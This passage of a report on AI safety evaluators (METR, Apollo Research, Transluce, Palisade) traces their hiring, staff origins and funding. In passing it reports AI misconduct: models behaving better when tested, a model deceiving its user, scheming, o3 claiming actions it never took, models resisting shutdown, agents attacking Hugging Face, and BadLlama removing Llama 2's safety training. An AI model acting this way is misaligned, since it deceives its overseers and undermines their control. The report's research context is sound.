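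| Period | People in the evaluation team or METR | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 6 or 7 | ARC's tax return |
| During 2023 | 18 to 24 | ARC's tax return, less the theory team |
| January to May 2024 | 25 to 33 | ARC's tax return, less the theory team |
| April 2026 | 30 | New York Times profile |
| Later in 2026 | About 35 | Business Insider |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 cover a whole period rather than a single day, so METR may have grown a little more after 2024 than the table suggests. Its staff page lists 25 technical and seven operations staff besides its leaders and policy staff, so the total in autumn 2026 may have been slightly above 35.

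A shortage of cash does not seem to explain the slow growth. METR finished 2024 with $5.4 million in net assets, about two-thirds of what it spent that year, and it also had the Audacious award.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

Barnes explained in the 2025 appeal that METR's central constraint was finding excellent new researchers and engineers. METR has to judge AI companies' arguments about the safety of their models, and these arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies train the models and build their safeguards. It therefore needs people who know the latest safety research, many of whom could work at the companies instead. Barnes concluded that METR had to "compete with labs directly for talent".

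She also wrote that fundraising limited recruitment "to some degree", because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. Barnes was asking for donations and so had reason to emphasise money, but "to some degree" makes her claim fairly modest. METR could afford to hire more people, though not necessarily to match the offers its preferred candidates were getting from frontier developers.

She thought some of METR's recruits might otherwise have worked at frontier developers, which is relevant to the question of displacement. She did not specify whether they would have done alignment research, evaluation or something else there.

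One of METR's recruits in autumn 2025, the senior economist Tom Cunningham, came from OpenAI, where he had been a data scientist. He joined the team that studies what AI systems can do, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). As well as testing models, METR was running a randomised trial of how much AI tools speed up software developers, with about 40 developers compared with 16 in its first trial. An economist is well suited to such work. Cunningham's job title at OpenAI does not suggest that he had been doing alignment research there.

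### New work and better-known recruits

METR's work moved closer to alignment research during 2025 and 2026. By late 2025 it had three main programmes: measuring AI capabilities, assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems across the industry, and studying monitoring, in which one AI system watches another for dangerous behaviour. METR also hoped to begin work in 2026 on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe because of what it is trying to do.

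In early 2026 METR added research on what AI systems are inclined to do, rather than what they can do. This is difficult because models often recognise a test and behave better during it. METR considered building very realistic simulations and using probes, a tool from interpretability research, to detect from a model's internal activations when it was thinking about being tested. METR was "investing heavily in hiring" at the time, according to its *Progress Report December* (2026).

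Ajeya Cotra joined METR in January 2026. She was well known in the field for forecasting AI progress and had overseen grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy. Grantmaking lost an experienced person when she moved, but no alignment team directly lost a researcher.

The worry about alignment research applies more closely to Ryan Greenblatt, who had been chief scientist at Redwood Research, one of the few nonprofits doing experimental alignment work in 2022. He was on METR's technical staff by autumn 2026, though METR's staff page does not give starting dates. METR and Redwood jointly investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so someone who moves between the two may continue with similar research.

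These three people are easy to trace because they were already prominent, and are unlikely to be typical. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes the other recruits from spring 2026 in general terms, including researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. METR also hired some of its best infrastructure contractors full-time, so contract work had become another way onto the staff, as the research assistant's job had been in 2023.

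METR also looked for candidates outside the AI safety field. It has a page on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics video channel, with a personal introduction by the channel's creator, Grant Sanderson, and a summary of METR's best-known studies for newcomers. Mathematicians and engineers who find METR this way are more likely to be new to the field than candidates who hear of a vacancy from a colleague in it.

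### The 2026 commitments

On 14 August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, more than eight times its spending in 2024. At the end of 2025 it had been seeking about $15 million for 2026, or $5 million for each of its three main programmes. It planned to spend the new money on those programmes, investigating AI incidents, and tracking whether AI systems had begun to speed up their own development.

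Commitments are promises of money that may arrive over several years, so their total is not METR's annual budget. Protos doubled the total to get "annualized funding commitments" of $142 million, but this assumes that donors will promise as much again in the next six months, which METR has given no reason to expect.

Even so, Barnes told Business Insider in 2026 that METR had raised substantial funding but was struggling to hire enough researchers because talent was scarce. Business Standard places the interview before the $71 million announcement. By then, METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, compared with $400,000 for the engineering lead two and a half years earlier.

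This modifies what she had written in 2025. If fundraising had been the main limit on recruitment, a large increase in money and pay should have filled the vacancies fairly quickly. Only a few months had passed, though, and METR's hiring process can include a trial of several weeks. Pay of $503,000 may also still be well below what the strongest candidates can earn at an AI company, especially if the company gives them shares, which METR cannot offer because it is a nonprofit.

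A job at METR now offers some of the inside access to unreleased models that once required a job at the developer. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave the six laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They make up about a sixth of METR's staff. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company may ask it to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly that something is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

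## Apollo Research: alignment researchers found an evaluator

Apollo Research started in London in May 2023, while ARC Evals was still part of ARC. Its founders came mostly from alignment research and planned to continue it while also testing models. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) introduced the eight starting members as "researchers and engineers with strong backgrounds in technical alignment research".

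The founders worried most that a model would appear to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones from the people overseeing it. They called this strategic deception or deceptive alignment, and Apollo now usually calls it scheming.

### An agenda in two halves

Apollo planned to test for deception by breaking it into parts, such as having goals, planning steps towards them, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances). Testing for the parts is less dangerous than trying to produce a fully deceptive model. Hobbhahn told a reader who asked that the team would first give models a lot of help, through prompts and fine-tuning, to see whether they could manage the parts of deception and then deception as a whole. It would then reduce the help to check whether the deception continued, and finally study which training methods made deception more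 likely.

The founders expected that a sufficiently capable model would eventually fool every test of its behaviour, so they also wanted to study models' internal workings. One of their two interpretability projects dealt with superposition, a neural network's tendency to store more concepts than it has neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The other was a new method they did not yet want to describe publicly. Interpretability methods were not ready for the most capable models, so Apollo developed them separately from the behavioural tests and hoped to combine the two later.

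Apollo said it would differ from ARC Evals in three ways. It would concentrate on deception and its prerequisites, while ARC Evals tested a wider range of abilities. It would use fine-tuning and interpretability from the start, while ARC Evals mostly used behavioural tests. It would also do basic interpretability research. Apollo called its approach "narrow and deep" and ARC's "broad and less deep". It also argued that a second, fairly independent team would be worth having even if it did the same work.

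Apollo's interpretability researchers worked for an evaluator but still did alignment research, so only Apollo's behavioural testing could take people away from the field. The founders wrote that the technical alignment problem still had to be solved, and that good auditing would let researchers make several attempts at it instead of one.

### Where the founders had worked

Three of the eight came from Conjecture, a London alignment research company. Beren Millidge had been its head of research. Lee Sharkey had been a research engineer there, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, and had worked on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to undo superposition by translating a network's activity into a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. Dan Braun had also been a research engineer there and had worked mostly on interpretability, according to Braun's *About me*. Apollo's founding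 was therefore partly a move of interpretability researchers from one London employer to another. This may have hurt Conjecture, but Sharkey and Braun kept working on the same subject.

Hobbhahn had no full-time employer in AI safety before Apollo. His EA Forum profile lists a PhD in machine learning in Tübingen, part-time work for the research institute Epoch, and independent safety research. He worked on AI forecasting at Epoch, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Lucius Bushnaq has a PhD in physics, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. The announcement gives only job titles for Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer.

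The eighth member, chief operating officer Chris Akin, was not an alignment researcher. He had spent more than 15 years growing start-ups, according to Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a mid-2023 funding request. By then Apollo had six technical staff, all with experience in interpretability or evaluation.

The team had shrunk from eight to seven because Millidge left. He was at Apollo from May to July 2023, according to his CV, and helped raise funds, set the research direction and hire the first team. He then co-founded Zyphra, an AI company he describes as an "open superintelligence company". Of the eight, he is the clearest loss to alignment research, but he left for an AI company after only about two months at the evaluator.

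The last column of the table is based on Apollo Research's *Team* page as of January 2026, and on the CV and MATS biographies.

| | Role in 2023 | Before Apollo | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive | PhD, Epoch, independent research | Still chief executive |
| Lee Sharkey | Research and strategy lead | Conjecture | Goodfire |
| Beren Millidge | Co-founder | Conjecture | Zyphra |
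| Chris Akin | Chief operating officer | Start-ups | Still chief operating officer |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Research scientist | PhD in physics | Goodfire |
| Dan Braun | Lead engineer | Conjecture | No longer listed |
| Mikita Balesni | Research scientist | Not stated | No longer listed |
| Jérémy Scheurer | Research scientist | Not stated | Still on the technical staff |

### The first money

Apollo was not a separate legal entity at first. The US charity Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor, and Apollo expected to leave the sponsorship within 6 to 12 months. In the announcement, Apollo estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year and said it could effectively use another $4–6 million. Five days later, it raised that second figure to $7–10 million after changing its hiring plans.

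In June 2023 Apollo received $1,535,480 for startup costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). It also had about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from other donors. This was enough to employ the existing team for about a year, but not to hire everyone Apollo wanted.

Apollo therefore asked for about $600,000 on Manifund, a site where individual grantmakers and members of the public fund projects. It wanted to hire three more engineers or scientists, each costing $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including a London salary, benefits, visa sponsorship, computing power and other overheads. Apollo received about $339,000, according to Manifund's ledger, enough to employ one or two of the three for a year. Most of this came from two grantmakers, Tristan Hume ($200,000) and Evan Hubinger ($100,000). Hubinger disclosed that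 he had mentored Hobbhahn in SERI MATS.

Open Philanthropy later gave Apollo $2,178,700 for general support. The date is uncertain, but the grant came after June 2023. It probably came before the interpretability team broke up in 2025, because Open Philanthropy named interpretability as one of Apollo's main activities. The two grants total $3.7 million, which would cover 15 people for 12 to 20 months at Apollo's estimate of the cost per person.

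### An early argument about displacement

When Hubinger made his grant, he was enthusiastic about Apollo's agenda, which he said was close to the one he would design for a new alignment organisation. But he worried that Apollo might attract people who would otherwise do safety work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, where they would have better access to the most capable models. He thought an arrangement with those companies would make this much less of a problem. Apollo did get such access, testing OpenAI's o1 before its public release, according to its *18-month update* (2024).

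Others on Manifund thought Apollo would mainly employ people who lacked a good place to work. Hume pointed out that an organisation in London could hire people who would struggle to get a US visa. Marcus Abramovitch, another supporter, believed that several of Apollo's staff could have worked at top AI companies. But he compared Apollo mainly with independent research, and much preferred Apollo. Apollo replied that many talented people in AI safety could not find jobs and had to move from one short grant to the next. It added that this favoured people without families, who are often less experienced.

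Apollo was asking for money when it wrote this, but its lower salaries make the argument more convincing. It estimated that it paid between a tenth and a half of what the frontier developers did, and said that a software engineer at Anthropic's London office earned £250,000 to £420,000 before shares. Anyone who also had an offer from a frontier developer would have given up at least half of that salary to join Apollo, so many of the people who joined probably had no such offer, or cared a great deal about Apollo's particular agenda.

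A year later, Apollo Research (2024) reported in a review of its first year that limited funding had made it harder to hire and keep people, some of whom took jobs in industry instead. Apollo could not match the salaries they expected or make firm offers quickly enough. It did not name these people or say whether they joined safety teams, but developers appear to have been much better placed than Apollo to hire the other's staff.

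### Hiring and headcount

Apollo Research advertised its first jobs in summer 2023. It planned to make one to three offers for the interpretability team and two to four for the evaluations team, with most hires starting between September and November. Bushnaq and Braun led interpretability with advice from Sharkey, while Balesni and Scheurer led evaluations with advice from Hobbhahn. Apollo had just hired its first full-time policy specialist, Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir.

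The announcement of this hiring round described the work in more detail than the qualifications. Apollo told interpretability applicants that their daily work would resemble existing public projects, including sparse coding, causal scrubbing and transformer circuits. Someone who recognised those projects had probably already studied interpretability and might well have applied to an alignment team. People on the evaluations team would prompt models, build simple agents and fine-tune models to bring out dangerous abilities, all of which a machine-learning engineer from outside the field could do.

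Apollo grew from 7 to 15 FTE in about eight months, according to its one-year review. In its Manifund request, it had predicted 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it had the money, so it reached the bottom of that range. New employees could usually contribute to the main projects within one or two weeks. Many may already have known the field, or the work may have been quick to learn, as Apollo has claimed about evaluation in general.

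In the second half of 2024, Apollo hired five more full-time staff, each its first choice for the job, and noted that applicants were becoming more senior. But it still wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries" and complained, as it had in May, that its leaders spent too much time raising money. It had enough cash for about nine months on average, which is a short time for an experienced person deciding whether to leave a secure job.

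By the end of 2025 Apollo was hiring a wider range of people. It advertised for research scientists and engineers who would enjoy fast experimental work, and for an engineer to test models from the major AI companies every couple of weeks. It also wanted two kinds of software engineer for its internal tools, a national security specialist for its first job in Washington, and its first full-time legal employee. Only the research scientist and engineer jobs clearly resembled those on an experimental alignment team.

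| Date | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 8 | Announcement, including Scheurer, who had yet to start |
| Mid-2023 | 7 | Funding request, after Millidge had left |
| May 2024 | 15 FTE | One-year review |
| December 2024 | Up to 20 | Five hires added to the 15, if nobody left |
| January 2026 | 21 | Names on the team page |

Of the 21 people at Apollo in January 2026, 12 were members of technical staff, four worked in governance, and five worked in leadership, security or operations. The staff had grown slightly during 2025 despite a lot of turnover. Sharkey, Bushnaq, Braun and Balesni had all left, so Apollo must have recruited several people that year just to stay the same size.

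Apollo also had close ties to MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS. Hobbhahn went through it and later became a mentor. Sharkey supervised several MATS participants' papers on sparse autoencoders and related methods, including *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Mentoring lets an employer see how a candidate does research before making an offer. Apollo's team page lists job titles but not previous training, so it is unclear how many of its staff came through the programme.

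### The interpretability team leaves

The interpretability team had a difficult first year. For six months it kept its work private because Apollo feared publication might help others build more capable models. Apollo later found that the lack of outside feedback had done more harm than it expected. The team's most ambitious project, a new way of dividing a network's activity into meaningful parts called the Local Interaction Basis, produced mostly negative results. Apollo concluded that it had moved on to large models before it was certain enough about small ones.

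By the end of 2024 the researchers had a more promising method. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, into components. The components had to add up to the original network, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

Sharkey told Filan (2025), in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, that without the third condition the method could return the whole network as a single component and explain nothing. He contrasted the approach with sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's activations (the results of its computations) rather than the parameters that perform those computations. He was unsure when the method would work on large models, and guessed between three months and three years.

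In December 2024 Apollo still wanted to expand its interpretability work. It argued that most interpretability research followed the same directions as research at the frontier developers, and that an organisation outside those companies should develop and criticise methods more independently. Apollo hoped to become that organisation and was looking for a large funder. A large donor had also commissioned it to propose a funding programme for the whole field, and Sharkey was leading a review of the field's open problems.

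Six months later, Sharkey had left Apollo for Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. Filan noted the recent move when he published the interview in June 2025. Bushnaq also moved to Goodfire. In a statement published by MATS, Sharkey says that his team developed parameter decomposition at Goodfire and "previously Apollo Research", which suggests that much of the group moved together.

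The evidence on the 2025 paper's other three authors is weaker. Braun, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel were not on Apollo's team page in January 2026. Braun's personal website still listed Apollo as his employer in September 2025, though such pages are often out of date. Apollo's team page showed no interpretability team by January 2026, but most technical employees had the same general title, and some may have used interpretability methods.

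Money probably contributed to the team's departure. Apollo's evaluations attracted customers and attention early. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the evaluations team built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the person it was working for. In 2024 the team found that several frontier models were capable of scheming when the situation gave them a reason to. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) contracted Apollo to develop tests for deception, and several AI companies wanted help with testing. Basic interpretability research had no comparable customer, so it needed a large donor, and the funding Apollo has described includes no such grant.

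Sharkey and Bushnaq stayed in alignment research. They worked on interpretability at Apollo for about two years, then continued that work at Goodfire, a start-up. Like Apollo, Goodfire is not a frontier developer, so the independent interpretability work that Apollo had wanted to build continued there. Both men now mentor for MATS while at Goodfire, and Sharkey asks applicants to his part of the programme for earlier work in interpretability or a very closely related field.

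### From sponsored project to company

Apollo wrote in the 2023 announcement that it had not decided whether to become a for-profit organisation and was unsure whether making a profit was fully compatible with reducing catastrophic risks. Selling audits or interpretability tools might fit its mission, but trying to maximise profits from them would create "obvious perverse incentives". Ideally, it said, donors or public bodies would pay for everything.

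Apollo sounded much more certain in the Manifund request a few weeks later. It planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year to grow faster and raise money from more sources. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose founding documents also commit it to a public purpose. Abramovitch supported the request but said he would prefer Apollo to become a nonprofit.

The change took two and a half years, and for a time Apollo seemed to be becoming an independent nonprofit instead. In late 2024 the Apollo Research AI Foundation, a new organization, gained nonprofit status in the United States, and Apollo planned to leave its fiscal sponsor early the next year. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. The announcement did not name the sponsor, so Apollo's staff may have stayed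 with Rethink Priorities throughout 2025 or moved to the foundation during that year.

Apollo was selling its services well before it changed its legal form. It had two commercial contracts by May 2024, and by the end of that year it reported income from governments and frontier developers. METR, by comparison, reported no fee income in 2024. Apollo therefore already had some of the incentives it had worried about as a sponsored project, though donors still paid for much of its work.

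The new company has investors as well as customers. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first funding round, which also included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not announce the amount. The company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Apollo expected donors to keep paying for part of its governance work and some research.

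To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors" who may put the mission before other considerations. They must be independent of the company and its funders. The first is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been an official adviser since April 2024. The other directors could outvote the mission directors on either the current three-seat board or a six-seat one, unless the rules give mission directors further powers. Apollo said it was still working on additional safeguards.

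Hobbhahn defended the general idea in a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026). He argued that some products can make advanced AI safer and earn a profit, because ordinary customers increasingly have the same problems that worry safety researchers. A company that uses AI agents to write code wants to know when they leak secrets or exceed their instructions, and a good monitor for those failures may also help catch a scheming model. He also expected automated safety research to need far more computing power, and thought investors could usually fund it faster than donors could.

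Hobbhahn's argument depends on whether lessons from today's customers apply to the more capable systems that matter most. If they do not, he wrote, making products is a distraction. He also described how a company could be "pulled sideways". AI companies that buy safety tests may also want capability tests and training environments, which are more profitable, and a founder can always find a reason why such work will eventually help safety. He said he was personally concerned about this kind of motivated reasoning.

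The worry is much the same as in 2023, and there is little evidence that Apollo has resolved it. Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most obvious area where profit and safety coincide, but acknowledged that nobody had verified this in practice. Stronger evidence would be Apollo turning down profitable work because it did nothing for safety, or publishing a finding that a major customer disliked.

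### What Apollo's staff work on in 2026

Evaluation is no longer Apollo's first research priority. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that tests of current models cannot predict what the next generation will do, so the research team now concentrates on what it calls the science of scheming. It studies whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. One current project examines whether misalignment gets worse as developers train models by trial and error on longer tasks. This work is much closer to alignment research than to measuring what a model can do, and it follows a 2025 joint study with OpenAI of training methods meant to reduce scheming. Some people Apollo hired as evaluators may therefore now be doing alignment research without having changed employer.

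Apollo's main product is Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write code. A customer's security team sets limits on what the agents may do. One part of the software blocks or redirects the agents in real time, and another records their work for later analysis. Researchers and product engineers work together on a monitoring team, and Apollo says it will publish its findings so that AI companies can improve their own monitors.

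The product has created jobs that did not exist at Apollo in 2023. In 2026 Apollo advertised for a product engineering manager, a full-stack engineer, a product security engineer and a "forward deployed" engineer, who usually works directly with customers. It said a shortage of people was the main obstacle to its monitoring work. It had also opened an office in San Francisco, so it now recruits in the same city as OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had three staff in May, and Apollo aimed to have more than ten there by the end of the year.

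## Transluce, Palisade Research, SecureBio and RAND

### Where Transluce came from

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, who both came from universities, launched Transluce in October 2024 to build open tools for understanding AI systems. The nonprofit was already combining interpretability with tests of other organizations' models when Apollo lost its interpretability team in 2025.

Steinhardt, the chief executive, is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former research scientist at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography on a Singapore government website. He studies how to make machine-learning systems reliable and aligned with human intentions. Transluce credits him with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, and with MMLU, a widely used benchmark, in its undated appeal for donations, *Fund Scalable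 Democratic Oversight of AI*.

Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, is a research scientist at MIT with a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences, according to the MATS page *Sarah Schwettmann*. She studies how neural networks represent information. Transluce says its tools build on a system she made that uses AI agents to investigate the inside of another model.

Neither founder seems to have left university research entirely. Steinhardt still runs his Berkeley group. McAleese's second count of the field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), lists that group with nine FTEs and Transluce separately with 15. MIT News still described Schwettmann as a research scientist when it reported on her work at Transluce.

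The staff have more varied backgrounds than the founders. Neil Chowdhury, a member of the founding team, previously worked on safety at OpenAI, according to MATS. Conrad Stosz, the head of governance, led the US government's centre for AI standards and had held AI policy jobs in the White House, Congress and the Department of Defense. In its appeal, Transluce describes its other technical staff as including former start-up founders, research scientists from Google DeepMind and gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but does not give numbers for each group. Schwettmann, and to some extent Steinhardt, came from university interpretability research, but there is little sign that most of the staff did.

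### Which of Transluce's work is third-party evaluation

When it launched, Transluce planned mainly to build tools for other evaluators. The founders wrote in their launch letter that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters" of their own systems' safety, and that outsiders should be able to examine the methods of any audit. Transluce planned to apply its tools first to open-weight models, then work with frontier developers and governments once other researchers had checked the tools.

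One of the first tools showed which neurons were active while a model answered a question. A reader of the letter tried it on a Llama model that had said there were no r's in "berry". The tool grouped the active neurons by subject, and one group concerned currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This is interpretability, and therefore alignment research, even though an evaluator might use the same tool to investigate a more serious failure.

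Transluce also builds tools for studying behaviour. Its best-known product, Docent, helps people analyse the long transcripts that AI agents produce. In 2023, METR's research assistants had to read such transcripts by hand. More than 25 organisations have used Docent, including METR, Apollo Research, Palisade and several AI companies. Docent contributed to the safety analysis of Anthropic's Claude 4 before release, but supplying a tool is different from carrying out an independent evaluation. If Anthropic's own staff used Docent to study Claude, their work would usually be classified as first-party testing.

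Transluce's tests of OpenAI's o3 are a much clearer case of third-party evaluation. Its researchers tested the model before release and found that it persistently claimed to have taken actions for users that it had not taken. They have also trained "investigator agents", models that search for prompts likely to bring out a particular behaviour in another model. The prompts must be realistic, because a strange string of characters that triggers bad behaviour is little evidence of what ordinary users will encounter. Using this method, Transluce found that some open-weight models tended to recommend self-harm. It also audited an open-weight model, as a demonstration, for behaviours that policy experts had specified.

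Someone who commented on the launch letter objected that open tools let a company run a test privately many times, adjust the model until it passes, and publish only the final result. An outside evaluator that runs the test as a service knows how many attempts the company made. Transluce did the o3 testing itself, which partly addresses the objection, but it still applies to companies that use Transluce's tools on their own models.

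In its appeal, Transluce expected to spend about 15% of new donations on evaluating model releases and risks of immediate public concern. It planned to spend 60% on expanding its existing research, including more research engineers, ten times as much computing power and a team to run its infrastructure. If it raised its full target of $11 million, evaluations would get $1.65 million and research $6.6 million. The two categories overlap, because much of the research produces evaluation methods. Even so, most of Transluce's technical jobs are probably closer to alignment research than METR's were in 2023. In his count, McAleese put Transluce under interpretability and METR and Apollo under evals.

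### Transluce's money and the people it wants

Transluce had income of $6.91 million in 2024 and spent $1.70 million, according to Siviq. It ended the year with net assets of $5.21 million, equal to its surplus, so it must have begun the year with no net assets. Its highest-paid officer received about $200,000, or 2.9% of income. The surplus meant Transluce could offer jobs in 2025 without waiting for another grant.

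In its later appeal, Transluce sought $11 million, more than six times its spending in 2024. It hoped to raise $2 million of this through Manifund, the site Apollo had used. About a fifth of its funding already came from earned revenue, and it was a contractor to the European AI Office. Transluce wanted to grow that revenue into a sustainable business and use donations to pay for public service work when customers wanted something else. It did not name its existing donors in the appeal.

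Transluce also said in a funding appeal that it regularly competes with top AI companies for staff "and win[s]". It gave no examples and had a reason to make the claim when asking for money, but its team includes former DeepMind scientists, which lends the claim some support.

Transluce advertised one job for people who know about mental health, child safety or a related social science. The pay was $250,000 to $500,000 a year plus benefits. Applicants did not need to be "a pure ML engineer" but should be comfortable adapting an existing set of tests. The work included refining the simulated users who talk to a chatbot, and improving the scoring rules and the instructions for the AI judge that applies them. A psychologist could contribute a great deal to such a test, for example by noticing that a simulated teenager in distress does not talk like a real one. Few people with that training would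 have been candidates for an alignment team.

### When Palisade Research began and what it does

Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies dangerous AI capabilities, was founded in 2023, according to Impala's *Palisade Research*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced grants to Palisade in the second half of that year, and the balance sheet on Impala lists $200,759 in cash for 2023. McAleese's list incorrectly gives the founding date as 2024, possibly because the US tax authorities ruled that year that Palisade was tax-exempt, according to Granted AI's *Palisade Research Inc*.

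Palisade's founding director, Jeffrey Ladish, came from computer security. He helped build Anthropic's information security programme through his consulting company, Gordian, according to Foresight Institute's *Jeffrey Ladish*. He had also helped dozens of technology companies, charities and other groups set up secure systems.

Palisade mostly tries to show the public and policymakers what AI systems can already do. Its early BadLlama project removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Researchers had already argued that this was possible, and Palisade wanted to prove it. A participant in a US Senate forum on AI used the result to challenge Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

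In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish said Palisade's work was partly evaluation, since it measured what successive models could do with the same kind of supporting software. He also wanted people to see a system deceive someone or carry out a task in the real world, because he thought they got lost in abstract arguments about superintelligence.

One of his examples was a system that hired people through Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs. It paid one worker to fill balloons and deliver them to an address, and another to buy and deliver greeting cards. GPT-4 used the website through an existing browser extension that let it click buttons and fill in forms, so Palisade did not have to program every step. Ladish suspected that the older GPT-3.5 would have been much worse at this, though he had not tested it.

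He concluded from the project that a task that needs a lot of specially written software today may need very little with the next model, so pushing current systems as far as possible gives an early view of what later ones will do easily. This is a reasonable guess about the direction of progress, but a successful demonstration, like red-teaming, does not show how often the system would succeed. Filan asked whether Palisade added much for someone who already used Claude or ChatGPT a lot. Ladish said that at some level it did not, and he encouraged people to try the models themselves. He thought Palisade could add most by combining a model with other tools, such as software that clones a voice and makes phone calls.

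Palisade's later work included more direct measurement. In 2025 it entered GPT-5 in elite capture-the-flag competitions, in which people solve hacking problems within a time limit. Palisade reported that GPT-5 came 25th in one of the hardest, beating 93% of the human competitors. Palisade also tested whether models would resist being shut down. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it. The shutdown study resembles Apollo's work on scheming because it tested what models are inclined to do as well as what they can do.

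### Did Palisade recruit from computer security?

Palisade began with three people. Ladish was executive director, Charlie Rogers-Smith was chief of staff, and Kyle Scott worked part time as treasurer and in operations. Rogers-Smith had written the 2022 guide to careers in technical alignment. Scott is presumably the Kyle Scott who was METR's treasurer.

In an early job advertisement, Palisade Research sought two research engineers who were skilled with language models or at software engineering and could explain their work clearly. The language-model skills included fine-tuning, designing rewards for training, and building the software that turns a model into an agent. Palisade described hacking experience as a "big bonus" but did not require it, and was willing to create a special job for a suitable hacker.

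The job paid $150,000 to $250,000 a year plus healthcare, and the engineer had to spend at least a quarter of their time in the Berkeley office. The hiring process was similar to METR's. Applicants took a coding test and a paid work test of two to eight hours, then had an interview and, ideally, a trial of one to three weeks. An applicant who could do the job could probably also have worked on an experimental alignment team.

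Palisade Research later listed 18 people on its staff page and gave previous jobs or training for eight of them. The page is undated but mentions the shutdown research.

| | Role at Palisade | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ladish | Executive director | Information security at Anthropic |
| Dmitrii Volkov | Head of research | Unfinished PhD in cybersecurity and formal methods; JetBrains; Kaspersky |
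| Benjamin Weinstein-Raun | Senior researcher | SecureDNA, Redwood Research, MIRI, Cruise |
| Jeremy Schlatter | Research engineer | MIRI, Google, OpenAI |
| Eli Tyre | Head of strategy | Center for Applied Rationality; contract work for MIRI and others |
| John Steidley | Chief of staff | Programming |
| Petr Lebedev | Head of science communication | Writer and director for the YouTube channel Veritasium |
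| Dave Kasten | Head of policy | AI policy nonprofit, McKinsey, Booz Allen, Activision Blizzard |

Ladish and Volkov, who direct the research, came from computer security. Volkov left his doctorate at Purdue to join Palisade, and had earlier worked on operating systems at the security company Kaspersky. But Weinstein-Raun and Schlatter had both worked at MIRI, one of the oldest alignment organisations, and Weinstein-Raun had also been at Redwood Research.

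Weinstein-Raun and Schlatter had also worked as ordinary software engineers, Weinstein-Raun on autonomous vehicles at Cruise and Schlatter at Google and other technology companies. Palisade does not give dates for these jobs, so it is unclear whether either of them joined directly from alignment research. While working for Palisade, Weinstein-Raun was also acting director of AI Impacts, another small research group.

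Six other members of technical staff, out of nine people in technical jobs, have no biography on the page, so it is unclear how many of them are security specialists. Evidence that Palisade recruited from computer security is therefore available only for its leaders. Palisade also hired from well outside both security and alignment. Lebedev had a doctorate in physics education research and had made dozens of popular science videos, while Kasten had been a management consultant and had worked in corporate strategy at a video game company.

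Palisade's technical team was smaller than the list of 18 implies. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated it at six FTEs. He used an AI research tool to find organisations and estimated their size from their websites, so his figures could be too high or too low. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that his figure of 10 for that centre should have been about 18. Part-time staff or later recruitment could explain the difference between Palisade's six FTEs and nine names.

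### Who paid for Palisade

Palisade's known grants came mostly from Open Philanthropy. Its first support came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, through two concurrent programmes that adjusted their grants to avoid funding the same thing twice.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $401,627 |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $164,000 |
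| June 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1,680,000 |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,843,463 |

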